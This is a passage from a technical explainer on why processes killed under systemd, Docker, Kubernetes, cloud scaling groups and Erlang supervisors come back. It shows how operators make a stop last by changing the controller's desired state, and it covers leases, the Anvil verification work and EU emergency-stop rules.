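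If a helper container has a rule of this kind, killing the helper with a signal that produces an exit code listed in the rule can also restart the main program. The operator would have to read the rules of every container in the pod to predict the effect of one signal.

Neither feature changes the number of pods. Kubernetes' *KEP-5307*, the proposal for the first set of rules, deliberately keeps the two levels separate. The Job controller, which manages pods that run to completion, acts only after a pod has terminated, and the kubelet handles everything before that. In the proposal's example of a long computation, the kubelet restarts the container in place after a program error, while the Job controller moves the pod to another node after a hardware failure.

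### Jobs, DaemonSets and static pods

Some kinds of pod have no replica count for an operator to set to zero. Deleting these pods is still futile, and each kind needs a different method to stop it.

| Kind | What determines the number of pods | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Job | how much of the work is unfinished | suspend or delete the Job |
| DaemonSet | how many nodes match | delete the DaemonSet, or change the condition so that no node matches |
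| Static pod | a file on the node | remove the file |

A Job runs pods until a given number have finished successfully. If an operator deletes a running pod, the Job controller creates another because the work is unfinished. The command `kubectl patch job/report -p '{"spec":{"suspend":true}}'` ends the running pods of a Job named `report` but keeps the Job itself. The Job runs no pods until someone sets `suspend` back to `false`, which makes this a latched stop. If the Job came from a CronJob, which creates Jobs on a schedule, the next Job will still start on time. The CronJob has its own `suspend` field, which prevents new Jobs from starting but doesn't end those already running.

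A DaemonSet runs one pod on every node that meets its conditions. Administrators use it for programs that each machine needs, such as log collectors. Deleting one of these pods leaves its node without a copy, so the controller creates a new one there. To stop all the copies without deleting the DaemonSet, administrators often add a condition that no node meets, such as a label that none of them has. The controller then removes all the pods.

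Static pods are the easiest to misjudge, because deleting one with `kubectl` doesn't stop its containers. The kubelet starts static pods from manifest files in a directory on its own node, often `/etc/kubernetes/manifests`, without any instruction from the cluster. Many clusters run their own central programs this way. The kubelet also publishes a copy of each static pod, which appears in `kubectl get pods` like any other pod. Deleting that entry removes only the copy, and the kubelet soon publishes another. To stop the pod, an operator has to log in to the node and move the manifest file out of the directory, because that file sets the desired state.

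### Who writes the desired number?

After an operator sets a Deployment's replica count to zero, an autoscaler, a deployment tool or a colleague applying a manifest can still change it. Kubernetes does not reserve the field for the operator who set it, and the controller will act on the current number.

An operator who tries to stop the pods can fail by changing the wrong object. A ReplicaSet that belongs to a Deployment gets its number of pods from that Deployment. If the operator scales the ReplicaSet to zero directly, the Deployment controller sets it back to the Deployment's number. If the operator deletes the ReplicaSet, its pods are deleted too, but the Deployment controller creates a new ReplicaSet because none matches the Deployment's current template. The new ReplicaSet normally has the same name as the old one, because Kubernetes derives the last part of the name from the template.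 The Deployment documentation warns users not to manage ReplicaSets that a Deployment owns.

By default, deleting the Deployment also deletes its ReplicaSets and their pods. The `--cascade=orphan` option leaves the pods running, so deleting the Deployment with it does not stop the program.

Most teams keep a Deployment's manifest in a file and resubmit it whenever they change something. If the file contains `replicas: 3`, running `kubectl apply -f mailer.yaml` overwrites a number that someone set with `kubectl scale`. For example, if an operator scales `mailer` to zero at 14:10 and a colleague submits the file at 15:00 to change a memory limit, `kubectl` reports that it has configured the Deployment, and three pods start sending invoices without the colleague having intended to start anything. To make the stop last, the operator also has to change the number in the file.

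A horizontal autoscaler changes the number of replicas according to load. In one example from the Kubernetes documentation, it keeps between 3 and 10 pods and targets an average processor use of 50%. If an operator manually lowers the number from 5 to 1, the autoscaler raises it to at least 3. The documentation therefore recommends leaving `replicas` out of the manifest when an autoscaler manages a Deployment, so that the manifest and the autoscaler don't both set the number.

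Autoscalers differ in how they treat a pod count of zero. KEDA, an add-on that scales programs by measures such as the length of a queue, routinely scales them to zero when there is no work and starts them again when work arrives. If an operator scales such a program to zero by hand, the next message in the queue can restart it, because zero is its normal idle state. KEDA's `autoscaling.keda.sh/paused-replicas` setting holds the number of pods at a chosen value until someone removes the setting. With any autoscaler, the operator can also delete the autoscaler first and then scale the program to zero, which avoids relying on how the autoscaler treats zero.

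Argo CD and Flux read manifests from a Git repository, where a team records every version of its files, and make the cluster match them. Each adds a second controller with its own desired state on top of Kubernetes, as Puppet does with systemd. Argo CD can apply changes automatically when the repository changes. If the team has also switched on self-healing, it reverts changes made directly in the cluster, usually within seconds. Flux reapplies the manifests at an interval the team chooses, such as ten minutes. So if someone sets the number of pods to zero with `kubectl scale`, Flux or a self-healing Argo CD will change it back to the number in Git.

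The lasting remedy is to set `replicas: 0` in the repository, but many teams require a second person to approve such a change, and an operator watching duplicate invoices go out may not want to wait. The operator can first stop the tool with `flux suspend kustomization apps` or, in Argo CD, `argocd app set mailer --sync-policy none`, then scale to zero and record the change in Git afterwards. If someone turns the tool back on before then, the pods return.

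Suspending a Flux Kustomization stops updates to every program it covers, and it often covers many. In Argo CD, the team may manage an application's settings through another application in Git, which can turn automatic updates back on after someone turns them off.

If the manifest in Git has never contained a `replicas` line, both tools generally leave the replica count alone. The count then stays at zero if an operator set it to zero, and changes made by an autoscaler also stay in place. This is convenient in an emergency, but the repository doesn't show whether the program is supposed to be running.

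### The same loop in the cloud

Cloud providers offer groups of virtual machines that work the same way. The customer sets the number of machines, and the provider creates or deletes machines to match it. If someone terminates a machine in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) Auto Scaling group, AWS starts another. Amazon's container service, ECS, runs copies of a program as tasks. When an operator stops a task that belongs to an ECS service, ECS starts a new one. If someone directly deletes a machine in a Google managed instance group, the group recreates it under the same name.

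| Group | What leads to a replacement | What lowers the desired number |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Auto Scaling group | `aws ec2 terminate-instances` | `aws autoscaling update-auto-scaling-group --auto-scaling-group-name workers --min-size 0 --desired-capacity 0` |
| ECS service | `aws ecs stop-task` | `aws ecs update-service --cluster prod --service mailer --desired-count 0` |
| Google managed instance group | `gcloud compute instances delete` | `gcloud compute instance-groups managed resize workers --size=0` |

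The AWS command changes the minimum too, because AWS rejects a desired number below the group's minimum. If the group has a scaling policy, a rise in load can increase the desired number again. Setting the maximum to 0 with `--max-size 0` prevents that, and the group then stays empty until someone raises the maximum.

An operator who suspects an intrusion may stop a machine in an AWS Auto Scaling group to preserve its disk for investigators. By default, AWS treats a machine that isn't running as unhealthy, so it terminates the machine, may delete its disk too, and starts a replacement. The operator can avoid this by detaching the machine from the group before stopping it, and can lower the group's desired number of machines at the same time.

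AWS also has a command for removing a single machine, `aws autoscaling terminate-instance-in-auto-scaling-group`, which requires either `--should-decrement-desired-capacity` or `--no-should-decrement-desired-capacity`. The first option lowers the desired number of machines by one, so AWS doesn't replace the machine. The second leaves that number unchanged, so AWS starts a replacement, which is useful when a worker has hung. `kubectl delete pod` has no such option and always leaves the desired number of pods unchanged.

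Google uses different commands for the two intentions. When `gcloud compute instances delete` deletes a machine, the group recreates it. `gcloud compute instance-groups managed delete-instances` instead makes the group delete the machine and reduce its target size by one.

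## Does it work to keep killing the worker, or to kill its supervisor?

An operator whose kill doesn't last may repeat it or kill the program that restarts the worker. Repeated kills sometimes work, because many controllers stop restarting a worker that ends too often or wait longer before each restart. An operator's kill counts the same as a crash, so the result depends on how fast the operator kills the worker and on the limits and delays that an administrator chose to handle crashes.

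### Six kills in ten seconds

By default, systemd allows a service five starts in 10 seconds, according to its current manual. Suppose a service with `Restart=always` has been running for days and an operator starts killing it once a second. After each of the first five kills, systemd waits 100 milliseconds and starts the service again. The restart after the sixth kill would be the sixth start in about five seconds, so systemd refuses it and marks the service as failed.

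The fifth kill is enough to stop the restarts if somebody started the service by hand just before. Poettering (2019), in *Excess of StartLimitBurst*, told a user that the limit applies to any kind of start, including `systemctl start` and `systemctl restart`. People who restart a service repeatedly for good reasons can therefore hit the limit. In 2013 a test on a Red Hat machine failed because systemd refused to start the name server `named`, reporting that the start request had "repeated too quickly". Michal Schmidt suggested in Red Hat's bug tracker that the test should clear the count on each pass through its loop.

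If the kills come more slowly, the service never reaches systemd's start limit. systemd counts starts over a 10-second period that begins with the first one, then begins a new count. An operator who kills the service every three seconds causes only four starts in each period, so the service returns every time. An operator who checks after each kill whether the service has come back will probably be too slow to reach the limit.

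According to the systemd manual page on units, an operator, a timer or a socket can still start a service that has reached the limit once the interval has passed, and automatic restarts then resume. An operator can start it sooner by clearing the count with `systemctl reset-failed`. A colleague may well do this, because systemd shows the service as "failed", just as it would after repeated real crashes.

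The sixth kill can also reboot the whole machine if an administrator has set `StartLimitAction=reboot`, which makes systemd reboot when a service reaches its start limit, in the hope that this clears the fault. If the service is enabled, it starts again at boot, so the operator has interrupted every program on the machine and the service is running again. Version 261 of systemd slows down repeated reboots by delaying a shutdown, by default, until the machine has been up for at least 15 seconds.

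### When the administrator has removed the limit

Many administrators don't want systemd to stop restarting a failed service. Stapelberg (2024), in *systemd: enable indefinite service restarts*, argues that on a server it is generally better to restart services indefinitely. If a service fails because another one it needs isn't ready yet, systemd restarts it until both are running, so the administrator doesn't have to list the dependency. If the dependency were listed, stopping one service would also stop those that depend on it, and people easily forget to start them again.

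GNU Taler's *DD 102*, a design document for an electronic payment system, adopts the same policy for its long-running services. It sets `StartLimitIntervalSec=0`, which turns the limit off, and `Restart=always` with a delay of 10 seconds, so a service comes back however many times it is killed. The document also lists 6 and 9 under `RestartPreventExitStatus=`. systemd treats plain numbers in that setting as exit codes and expects signals by name, so the 9 prevents a restart only when a program exits with code 9. An operator could easily read it as covering `kill -9`, but a service killed that way returns after 10 seconds.

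A longer restart delay can keep the limit from taking effect, even if the limit itself is unchanged. A post on Savannah, a site that hosts free software projects, recommends a five-second delay for coturn, a server that relays internet calls. It explains that under the default limit, a service will restart forever if the delay is at least three seconds. The sixth start comes five cycles after the first, so it falls outside the 10-second period if each cycle lasts more than two seconds, and a three-second delay leaves a margin.

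Other administrators want systemd to pause and then try again. In a 2023 discussion on a Fedora mailing list, Chris Adams complained that someone has to intervene after a service exceeds its limit. He wrote that older programs such as classic init paused a misbehaving service for a while and then restarted it. Someone replied with a suggestion to combine a very large limit with `RestartSteps=`, the setting that makes the delay grow.

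The administrator chooses a first delay, a longest delay and a number of steps between them. systemd multiplies the delay by the same ratio at each step:

ratio = (longest delay / first delay)^(1 / steps)

The manual's example goes from 10 to 160 seconds in four steps, so each delay is 16^(1/4) = 2 times the previous one. With a first delay of 0.1 seconds, a longest delay of 100 seconds and three steps, the delays would grow tenfold each time, from 0.1 to 1, 10 and 100 seconds. Neither series allows six starts within 10 seconds, so the service never reaches the default limit and always restarts. But after several kills it may stay down for more than a minute and a half, long enough for an operator to conclude that it has stopped for good.

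### How Erlang passes the failure upward

By default, an Erlang supervisor allows one restart in five seconds, according to the Erlang/OTP design guide. If another is needed within that time, the supervisor stops all its workers and then itself. The supervisor above it must then either restart it or stop as well. The idea is that a fault that survives a small restart may disappear after a larger one.

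Suppose a supervisor with default settings runs a database connection, a cache and a mailer, all of them `permanent`. An operator kills the mailer with `exit(Pid, kill)`, and the supervisor starts a new one. Three seconds later the operator kills the new mailer too. The supervisor then shuts down the database connection and the cache, which were working properly, and exits. If its parent supervisor lists it as `permanent`, the parent restarts it at once, and it starts all three workers again, including the mailer.

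The supervisor adds up the restarts of all its workers, so killing the mailer and then the cache within five seconds has the same effect. If an operator kills a hung worker to get a fresh one and another worker crashes four seconds later, the supervisor stops restarting its workers, although neither event alone would exceed the limit.

With several levels of supervisors, it can take many kills before the top one gives up because, as the guide warns, their restart limits multiply. If the top supervisor and the one below it each allow 10 restarts, a crashing worker restarts 100 times, which the guide calls "probably excessive". The guide suggests allowing three at the top.

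The guide's figure is a rounded one. With a limit of *a* restarts at the lower level and *b* at the upper, the lower supervisor gives up at every (a + 1)th kill, and the upper one gives up when this has happened b + 1 times. The number of kills needed is

(a + 1) × (b + 1).

If supervisors at two levels each allow 10 restarts, the worker returns after each of the first 120 kills and stays down after the 121st. With the default limit at both levels, four kills are enough. The kills must come quickly in both cases, because each supervisor counts only the restarts in its most recent time window. A supervisor that allows five restarts in 30 seconds will keep restarting a worker that is killed every seven seconds.

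When the top supervisor gives up, its application (in Erlang, a set of processes that start and stop together) ends. In many installations this also ends the whole Erlang system, which systemd treats as a single Unix process. If systemd runs that process with `Restart=always`, it starts everything again.

### Longer and longer delays

Docker does not limit the number of restarts under the policy `always`. In the older version of Docker's source code described earlier, the first restart comes after 0.1 seconds, and the delay doubles each time, up to a maximum of one minute. The first ten delays add up to 102.3 seconds, and every later delay is one minute. If a container runs for at least 10 seconds before it ends, the delay goes back to 0.1 seconds.

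These delays apply when an operator kills the container's main process from outside Docker. Using `docker kill` normally cancels the restart, because Docker treats it as a deliberate stop. The `on-failure` policy also lets an administrator limit the number of restart attempts. With a limit of five, the sixth `kill -9` leaves the container down, even if the kills were days apart, because a long run resets the delay but not the attempt count.

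Kubernetes' CrashLoopBackOff delays grow similarly. Under the long-standing defaults, the kubelet restarts the container immediately after the first crash, waits 10 seconds after the second, and doubles the delay after each further crash, up to five minutes. The delay resets after the container has run for 10 minutes without a problem. Newer versions let administrators lower the maximum for a node, and an optional setting starts the delay at one second and caps it at 60.

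The table shows the delay after each kill if the operator always kills the worker soon after it starts:

| Kill | systemd, default settings | systemd, manual's `RestartSteps=` example | Docker, `always` | Container in a Kubernetes pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1 s | 10 s | 0.1 s | none |
| 2nd | 0.1 s | 20 s | 0.2 s | 10 s |
| 3rd | 0.1 s | 40 s | 0.4 s | 20 s |
| 4th | 0.1 s | 80 s | 0.8 s | 40 s |
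| 5th | 0.1 s | 160 s | 1.6 s | 80 s |
| 6th | stays down | 160 s | 3.2 s | 160 s |
| 7th | – | 160 s | 6.4 s | 300 s |
| 11th | – | 160 s | 60 s | 300 s |

Deleting whole pods avoids the restart delay. The ReplicaSet controller replaces a missing pod immediately, and the new pod starts with no delay because the kubelet tracks the delay separately for each pod. Operators sometimes delete a pod in CrashLoopBackOff to make the program try again at once. This works against someone who wants the program to stop. After seven quick kills inside the pod, the program would stay down for five minutes, but after a deletion it is back within seconds. Unlike a ReplicaSet, a Job has a retry limit, six by default, so an operator can end it by making its pods fail often enough.

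A long restart delay can still help in an emergency. Nothing in the container is running while it waits to restart, so the operator has up to one minute in Docker, or five in Kubernetes, to find the command that stops it properly.

### Killing the program that does the restarting

If the operator instead kills the Docker daemon, the containers usually keep running, because containerd starts them through small helper processes and they don't depend on the daemon. If the `live-restore` setting is off, which is the default, the next daemon shuts down the containers it finds still running and then starts those whose restart policy calls for it. If the setting is on, the next daemon takes over the running containers without interrupting them.

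The `live-restore` setting also affects an orderly shutdown. When an operator runs `systemctl stop docker`, a daemon without `live-restore` stops its containers before it exits. With `live-restore`, the containers keep running without a daemon, and `docker stop` can't stop them until the daemon is back.

An operator could kill the daemon first and the worker second. The worker then stays down only as long as the daemon does. Docker's packages install a systemd service file that restarts the daemon after two seconds, with a limit of three starts a minute. The new daemon then starts any container that has ended and has the policy `always`. To stop the worker for good, the operator would also have to keep the daemon down, and then no container on the machine would recover from a crash.

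In Kubernetes the ReplicaSet controller is part of a larger program, the controller manager. If the controller manager dies, all pods keep running, and the kubelet on each node still restarts their containers. Pods that an operator deletes stay gone, but failed pods elsewhere in the cluster aren't replaced either. The effect doesn't last, because on many clusters the controller manager is a static pod, which the kubelet restarts. Clusters with several central machines also keep spare copies, one of which takes over within seconds. The restarted or spare copy then counts the pods and creates the missing ones. Customers of a cloud provider's Kubernetes service usually can't reach the controller manager at all.

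Killing the kubelet can increase the number of running copies. The containers on its node keep running, but the node stops reporting to the cluster. After a little under a minute, Kubernetes treats the node as unreachable, and about five minutes later the controller creates replacements for its pods on other nodes. The old pods are marked for deletion by then, but they keep running because there is no kubelet to stop them. If all three `mailer` pods were on that node, six copies would be sending invoices until the kubelet returned and shut down the old ones. Normally the kubelet returns well before the replacements are created, because the service file in Kubernetes' own packages makes systemd restart it after 10 seconds, with no limit on restarts.

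An Erlang supervisor is different because its workers are linked to it and normally die with it. If an operator sends the supervisor `kill`, its parent supervisor restarts it unless it is `temporary`, and the new supervisor starts every worker on its original list.

In several of these cases systemd restarts the supervisor, and Linux doesn't let the operator kill systemd. systemd is process 1, the first process on the machine, and the kernel discards any signal that process 1 hasn't set up a handler for. No program can handle SIGKILL, so `kill -9 1` does nothing.

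systemd can still hang or crash because of a bug, and some machines have a device that deals with this. A hardware watchdog is a timer that reboots the machine unless a program contacts it regularly. If an administrator sets `RuntimeWatchdogSec=30s`, systemd contacts the watchdog at least every 15 seconds, and if it falls silent for 30 seconds, the machine reboots and starts its enabled services. The setting is off by default. Where it is on, an operator who managed to freeze systemd would get the worker back after a reboot.

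### Two programs that restart each other

Docker restarts the container, systemd restarts Docker, and the hardware may restart systemd. An operator who follows this chain of supervisors upward eventually reaches a program or configuration file that controls whether the rest runs. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang and folklore, has a story about two programs that an operator couldn't stop this way.

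In the mid-1970s, support staff at Motorola found a security hole in Xerox's CP-V operating system that let an ordinary program gain full control of the machine. They reported it, but Xerox did nothing for a long time. To demonstrate the hole, they wrote two background programs, Robin Hood and Friar Tuck, and got them running on Xerox's main development machine.

Tape drives on the machine began rewinding in the middle of jobs, and the console printed insults between the two programs, Robin Hood and Friar Tuck. When Xerox's programmers found Robin Hood and killed it, it printed a call for help, Friar Tuck printed a promise to rescue it, and a new copy of Robin Hood was running within milliseconds. Killing Friar Tuck failed in the same way, because each program watched the other and started a new copy whenever the other died.

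Getting rid of both programs meant killing the second before it detected that the first was gone, which was hardly possible by hand. The programmers deliberately crashed the machine instead, but both programs came back when it restarted because they had added themselves to the list of programs started at boot. The staff finally started the machine from a clean tape and reinstalled the operating system.

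The story is an anecdote whose details may have been embellished, but the mechanism needs very little code. Neither program supervised the other, so there was no outermost supervisor for an operator to stop. The operating system should have had that role, but the two programs had modified it.

An administrator can build the same loop in systemd by giving two services `Upholds=` lines that name each other. If an operator stops one, systemd starts it again because the other is still running. Since systemd does the restarting, `systemctl mask --now` with both names should end the loop. If two processes in the same service restart each other without systemd's help, `systemctl stop` ends them together because systemd signals every process in the service's control group, including new copies. On recent Linux kernels, an administrator can also kill the whole group at once by writing `1` to its `cgroup.kill`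 file, and a process can't escape by starting a new copy during the kill.

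## Why must a stop go to the controller, and what makes it last?

Killing the worker, killing it again and killing its supervisor usually fail for the same reason. The argument has two premises:

1. A controller acts to make what is running match its desired state.
2. Killing a worker changes what is running and leaves the desired state alone.

If the desired state still includes the worker, a working controller will therefore start it again.

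Kubernetes stores the desired state as a number. systemd stores no such number for a service, but `Restart=always` gives a running service the equivalent, a standing instruction to keep it running. `systemctl stop` withdraws that instruction by setting `forbid_restart`. A service with `Restart=no` has no such instruction, so it stays stopped after a kill.

An operator can make a stop last by changing the controller's desired state, so that the controller no longer tries to start the worker. A controller that works by reconciliation will even remove a copy that somebody else starts. Disabling the controller instead would leave its other workers without repair. Blocking the start, as `systemctl mask` does, leaves a tool such as Puppet requesting a start at every run, and the worker returns at the first request after someone removes the block.

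### The argument in temporal logic

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Anvil*, turned the first premise into a precise property, which they call eventually stable reconciliation, and proved it for three Kubernetes controllers. If the desired state stops changing, the actual state must eventually match it and go on matching it. Their formula is

∀d. □(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d))

The letter *d* stands for a description of a desired state, such as "three replicas". At any moment, desire(d) is true if *d* is the current desired state, and match(d) is true if the cluster matches *d*. The symbol ∀d means "for every description *d*", and ⇒ means "if the left side is true, so is the right side". The square and the diamond come from temporal logic, a branch of logic for statements that can be true at one moment and false at another:

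- □P, "always P", means that P is true now and at every later moment.
- ◇P, "eventually P", means that P is true now or at some later moment.

◇□match(d) therefore means that the cluster will eventually match *d* and keep matching it from then on. If the two symbols were swapped, as in □◇match(d), the cluster would only have to match *d* repeatedly, so workers could keep disappearing as long as they kept coming back. The □ at the start of the full formula applies the rule from every moment, whatever happened before.

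Sun and colleagues illustrate the formula with four cases:

| What happens | Is the formula true? |
|---|---|
| The desired state stays at *d*, and the cluster never matches it | no |
| The desired state stays at *d*, and the cluster matches it but later departs from it | no |
| The desired state changes from *d₁* to *d₂* and stays there, and the cluster eventually matches *d₂* for good | yes |
| The desired state never stops changing | yes, because the formula then requires nothing |

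The last case is a necessary exception because no controller can reach a desired state that keeps changing. A controller also can't predict whether the desired state will change later. Sun and colleagues therefore expect a controller with this property to reach any desired state that stays fixed for long enough.

Suppose the desired state of `mailer` is three replicas and an operator deletes one pod. Now match(d) is false but desire(d) is still true, so the formula requires the cluster to return to three replicas. If the operator instead changes the desired state to zero replicas, the same formula requires the cluster to reach zero and stay there.

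The formula sets no time limit, because Sun and colleagues did not want to commit to one, so "eventually" could mean a tenth of a second or half an hour.

### What the proof covers

Sun and colleagues wrote new controllers for ZooKeeper, which programs use to coordinate, RabbitMQ, which passes messages between programs, and FluentBit, which collects logs. The verification tool Verus checked each controller's proof against its code. Each proof has two parts. The first shows that faults and conflicts with other controllers eventually stop while the desired state stays fixed. The second shows that the controller then reaches the desired state from any situation that earlier steps and faults could have left. Each controller took about two and a half person-months to write and verify, with 4.5 to 7.4 lines of proof for every line of code.

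The proofs allow for the controller crashing and losing its memory, and for any request it sends failing. These faults can happen any number of times, but the proofs assume that they eventually stop, because a controller that crashed at every step would never finish anything.

This model doesn't include an operator who kills a worker. For ZooKeeper, match(d) only checks that the right objects exist in Kubernetes' data store, including one that holds the number of replicas. Killing a ZooKeeper process changes none of these objects, so match(d) stays true. Other parts of Kubernetes, which Sun and colleagues did not verify, replace the process. Their result therefore strongly supports the first premise at the top of the chain, where a controller maintains stored objects. For the programs further down, which start and end processes, the evidence for the premise is their design and long experience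 with them.

The proofs also depend on correct descriptions of everything outside the controller. When Sun and colleagues ran 993 functional tests on the finished controllers, they found one bug, in the ZooKeeper controller. Their description of ZooKeeper's interface had left out what happens when ZooKeeper is misconfigured, and in that case the controller got stuck. In 854 further tests, they crashed the controllers at random moments, and every controller recovered.

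### When a premise fails

Most controllers have no such proof, and some fail to reach the desired state. In an example of a common bug from Sun and colleagues, a controller has to create a network service, then a configuration, then the application itself, but it crashes after the first step. When it restarts, it checks only whether the service exists, finds that it does, and never creates the configuration. Two testing tools found 70 bugs that kept 16 popular controllers from ever reaching the desired state. One of the tools, described in *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022), found 46 serious bugs of various kinds in ten controllers, and developers had fixed 22 of them when the paper appeared. *Garen* (2026) analyzed 51 bugs in which Kubernetes controllers worked from inconsistent information. Many remained unresolved, and developers often rejected proposed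 fixes because they would break older software or slow it down.

A broken controller may leave a killed worker down, and the operator may mistake this for a successful stop. If someone repairs or restarts the controller a week later, the worker comes back. The operator may make the same mistake when a supervisor has reached its restart limit, because the worker is down but nobody has withdrawn the instruction to run it. A broken controller may also fail to carry out a change to zero workers.

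There may also be other controllers. *Kivi* (2023), a tool that searches for conflicts between Kubernetes controllers, models them as separate processes that act on the same stored state in no fixed order. A single controller can also conflict with itself. Sun and colleagues found that the official RabbitMQ controller could give the same name to objects from two different RabbitMQ clusters. The controller then endlessly overwrote each cluster's object to match the other cluster's description. An operator who changes one of two competing descriptions may see the change take effect and then disappear.

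Finally, a controller may reject the change. The official RabbitMQ controller doesn't let anyone lower the number of replicas, because doing so could lose data. Sun and colleagues proved that their own version never lowers it either. Setting the number of replicas to zero therefore can't stop such a cluster. Deleting the cluster's description works, because Kubernetes then removes the cluster's objects, though not always immediately.

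### A worker that outlives its own deletion

Changing the desired state is necessary when a working controller would otherwise restore the worker, but it may not be enough, because the change also has to reach the machine where the worker runs.

Suppose `mailer` has three pods, A, B and C, and at 14:05 the machine running B loses its connection to the cluster's central machines but can still reach the mail server. At 14:10 an operator scales `mailer` to zero. Kubernetes sets a deletion time on all three pods, and A and C shut down. The kubelet on B's machine never receives the instruction, so B keeps sending invoices. The ReplicaSet controller doesn't count pods with a deletion time, so its count matches the desired state of zero and it does nothing more, even though B is still running.

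AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* describes the same behavior. Pods on a disconnected machine keep running, and the kubelet can't evict them until the connection returns. *KUBEDIRECT* (2026) proposes a faster way for Kubernetes' controllers to exchange messages. It guarantees that the cluster will reach the desired number of pods, but explicitly assumes that the whole chain of controllers is repeatedly in contact for long enough to pass a message from one end to the other.

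In the example, `kubectl get pods` lists B as "Terminating" until the connection returns and the kubelet ends B. An impatient operator might remove the entry with `kubectl delete pod --force --grace-period=0`. According to Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods*, a forced deletion frees the pod's name without waiting for the kubelet to confirm that the pod has ended. For a StatefulSet, whose pods have fixed names, the controller can then create a second pod with the same identity. If both copies act as the same member of a database cluster, they can destroy data. The operator also loses the one visible sign that B might still be running.

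Kubernetes recommends repairing the connection or waiting for it to return, and removing the machine's own record from the cluster only after confirming that the machine is dead. An operator who can't wait has to reach B by another route, for example by switching off the machine through the cloud provider's console or blocking its access to the mail server.

### Permission that runs out

A worker behind a broken connection can't receive an instruction to stop, but it can follow a rule it already has. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed such a rule for a different problem, keeping copies of files consistent across many machines. (This is Cary Gray, not the Gray who studied failures at Tandem.) A lease gives its holder a right for a limited time. In the paper's example, a workstation fetches a program file from a server with a 10-second lease, during which it can use its copy without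 checking with the server. If someone installs a new version, the server waits until the workstation approves the change or the lease expires. The server never has to wait more than 10 seconds for a workstation it can't reach, because by then the workstation has lost the right to use its old copy without checking.

Leases can also be used to stop workers, although Gray and Cheriton did not discuss this use. A worker may run only while it holds a valid lease, which the controller must renew regularly. To stop the worker, the controller stops renewing the lease. Once the lease expires, the controller can treat the worker as stopped even if it can't reach the machine.

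This only works if the worker stops before the controller counts it as stopped. Gray and Cheriton therefore give the holder a slightly shorter term than the one the server counts:

holder's term = server's term − delivery time − allowance for clock differences

With a 10-second lease, 0.1 seconds for delivery and an allowance of 0.2 seconds, the worker has to stop 9.7 seconds after it receives the lease. If the worker's clock runs much too slowly, or the controller's much too fast, the worker may still be running when the controller counts it as gone. For files, the opposite errors only cause extra messages, but a worker with a fast clock might stop before it could renew the lease.

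A controller that crashes can lose its list of leases. Gray and Cheriton's simplest remedy for a file server is to record only the longest term it has granted and, after a restart, to wait that long before allowing changes. A controller of workers could do the same. By the end of the wait, any worker that had not renewed its lease would have lost its permission.

With this method, a network failure also stops workers that nobody wanted to stop. With a 10-second lease, pod B in the example would have ended by about 14:05:10, five minutes before the operator decided to stop anything. That would have been lucky for `mailer`, but in most network failures the workers are healthy and their users need them. AWS calls the opposite behavior, in which pods keep running through a disconnection, static stability and presents it as a benefit.

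If a lease lasts *L* seconds, a worker can run for up to *L* seconds after the operator's stop, and any disconnection longer than *L* ends every worker it cuts off. Shorter leases also require more renewal messages. For the file system that Gray and Cheriton measured, 10 seconds was a good choice because it cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to about a tenth, and longer leases saved little more. The lease length for workers needs a separate calculation, in which the main harm to weigh is an unwanted shutdown.

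A lease also needs to be enforced, because a faulty worker may keep running after its lease ends. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers crashes and lost messages but not machines that behave arbitrarily. A separate program on the same machine could kill the worker when the lease ends, or the mail server could reject messages from any worker without a valid lease. If the worker exits when its lease ends and systemd has `Restart=always`, systemd starts a new copy 100 milliseconds later. The program must obtain a lease before it does any work, so that the new copy waits instead of sending invoices.

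### The emergency stop on a machine

When a lease runs out, the worker stops, but the controller can grant a new lease a moment later. Restarts like this are a long-standing danger in factories, where a press that starts again by itself can crush the hand of the person who stopped it, so machine designers use latched stops to prevent them.

The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires an emergency stop button to stay engaged after the operator lets go, keeping the stop command in force until someone deliberately releases the button. In the text as consolidated on 29 May 2026, releasing the device "shall not restart the machinery or related product but only permit restarting". Someone must then operate a separate start control to run the machine again.

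The separate start lets the operator check the machine first. Under the regulation, the operator must be able to make sure from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, early enough for people to get away.

The regulation doesn't apply to ordinary computers, since it excludes information technology equipment that falls under the EU's electrical safety rules. Several of its requirements nevertheless address faults that operators also meet in software:

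| Requirement for machinery | Corresponding fault in software |
|---|---|
| The stop control has priority over the start controls | A start request cancels a stop job that is waiting in systemd's queue |
| Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command | A configuration reload made systemd lose a stop that was under way |
| The machine must not start unexpectedly when power or a network connection returns | A container under `always` starts when the Docker daemon restarts |
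| The stop controls must also stop related equipment if it would be dangerous to leave it running | A socket stays open after its service stops and starts the service again |

Few software stops fully meet the rule for emergency stops. `systemctl mask --now` comes close, because `systemctl unmask` only removes the block, and someone or something still has to request a start. But resuming a suspended Kubernetes Job also starts its pods, and turning Flux back on can start every pod that the manifests in Git call for. To keep the start separate, an operator can set `replicas: 0` in Git before turning Flux back on, then raise the number after checking the program.

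### Why a web service and a press differ

Under the regulation, a machine may start only when someone deliberately operates a control, and the same applies to restarting it after a stoppage, "whatever the cause". `Restart=always` does nearly the opposite and restarts the service regardless of why it stopped.

The difference comes from how often each kind of ending occurs and how much harm each mistake does. People often stop a press to reach into it. Undoing such a stop can crush a hand, while leaving a fault unrepaired usually only reduces production. For a web server, nearly all unexpected endings are crashes, an unwanted restart usually does little damage, and every minute of an outage affects users.

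As an exception, the regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart after a stoppage without anyone's intervention, provided this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer therefore has to consider what a restart could do. In systemd or Docker, a restart policy depends at most on how the process ended, so the administrator has to consider the consequences when choosing it. Although systemd treats them both as ordinary programs, a service that sends payments or deletes files may need to stay stopped until someone restarts it, as a press does, while a web server can restart automatically.

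### The order of work

The argument and its exceptions lead to a sequence of steps for stopping a worker so that it stays stopped.

1. **Find every controller.** On a Linux machine, `systemctl status` followed by a process number shows which service the process belongs to. In Kubernetes, each pod's record names its owner, and the owner's record may name another. Autoscalers and Git tools don't appear as owners, so the operator has to look for them separately. The chain can be long. *WVA* (2026), an autoscaler for AI models, only calculates how many copies should run and leaves it to Kubernetes' horizontal autoscaler to apply the number.
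2. **Change the desired state at the highest controller.** A change further down lasts only until a controller above it overwrites it. This step comes before ending the worker because otherwise a replacement may start in between.
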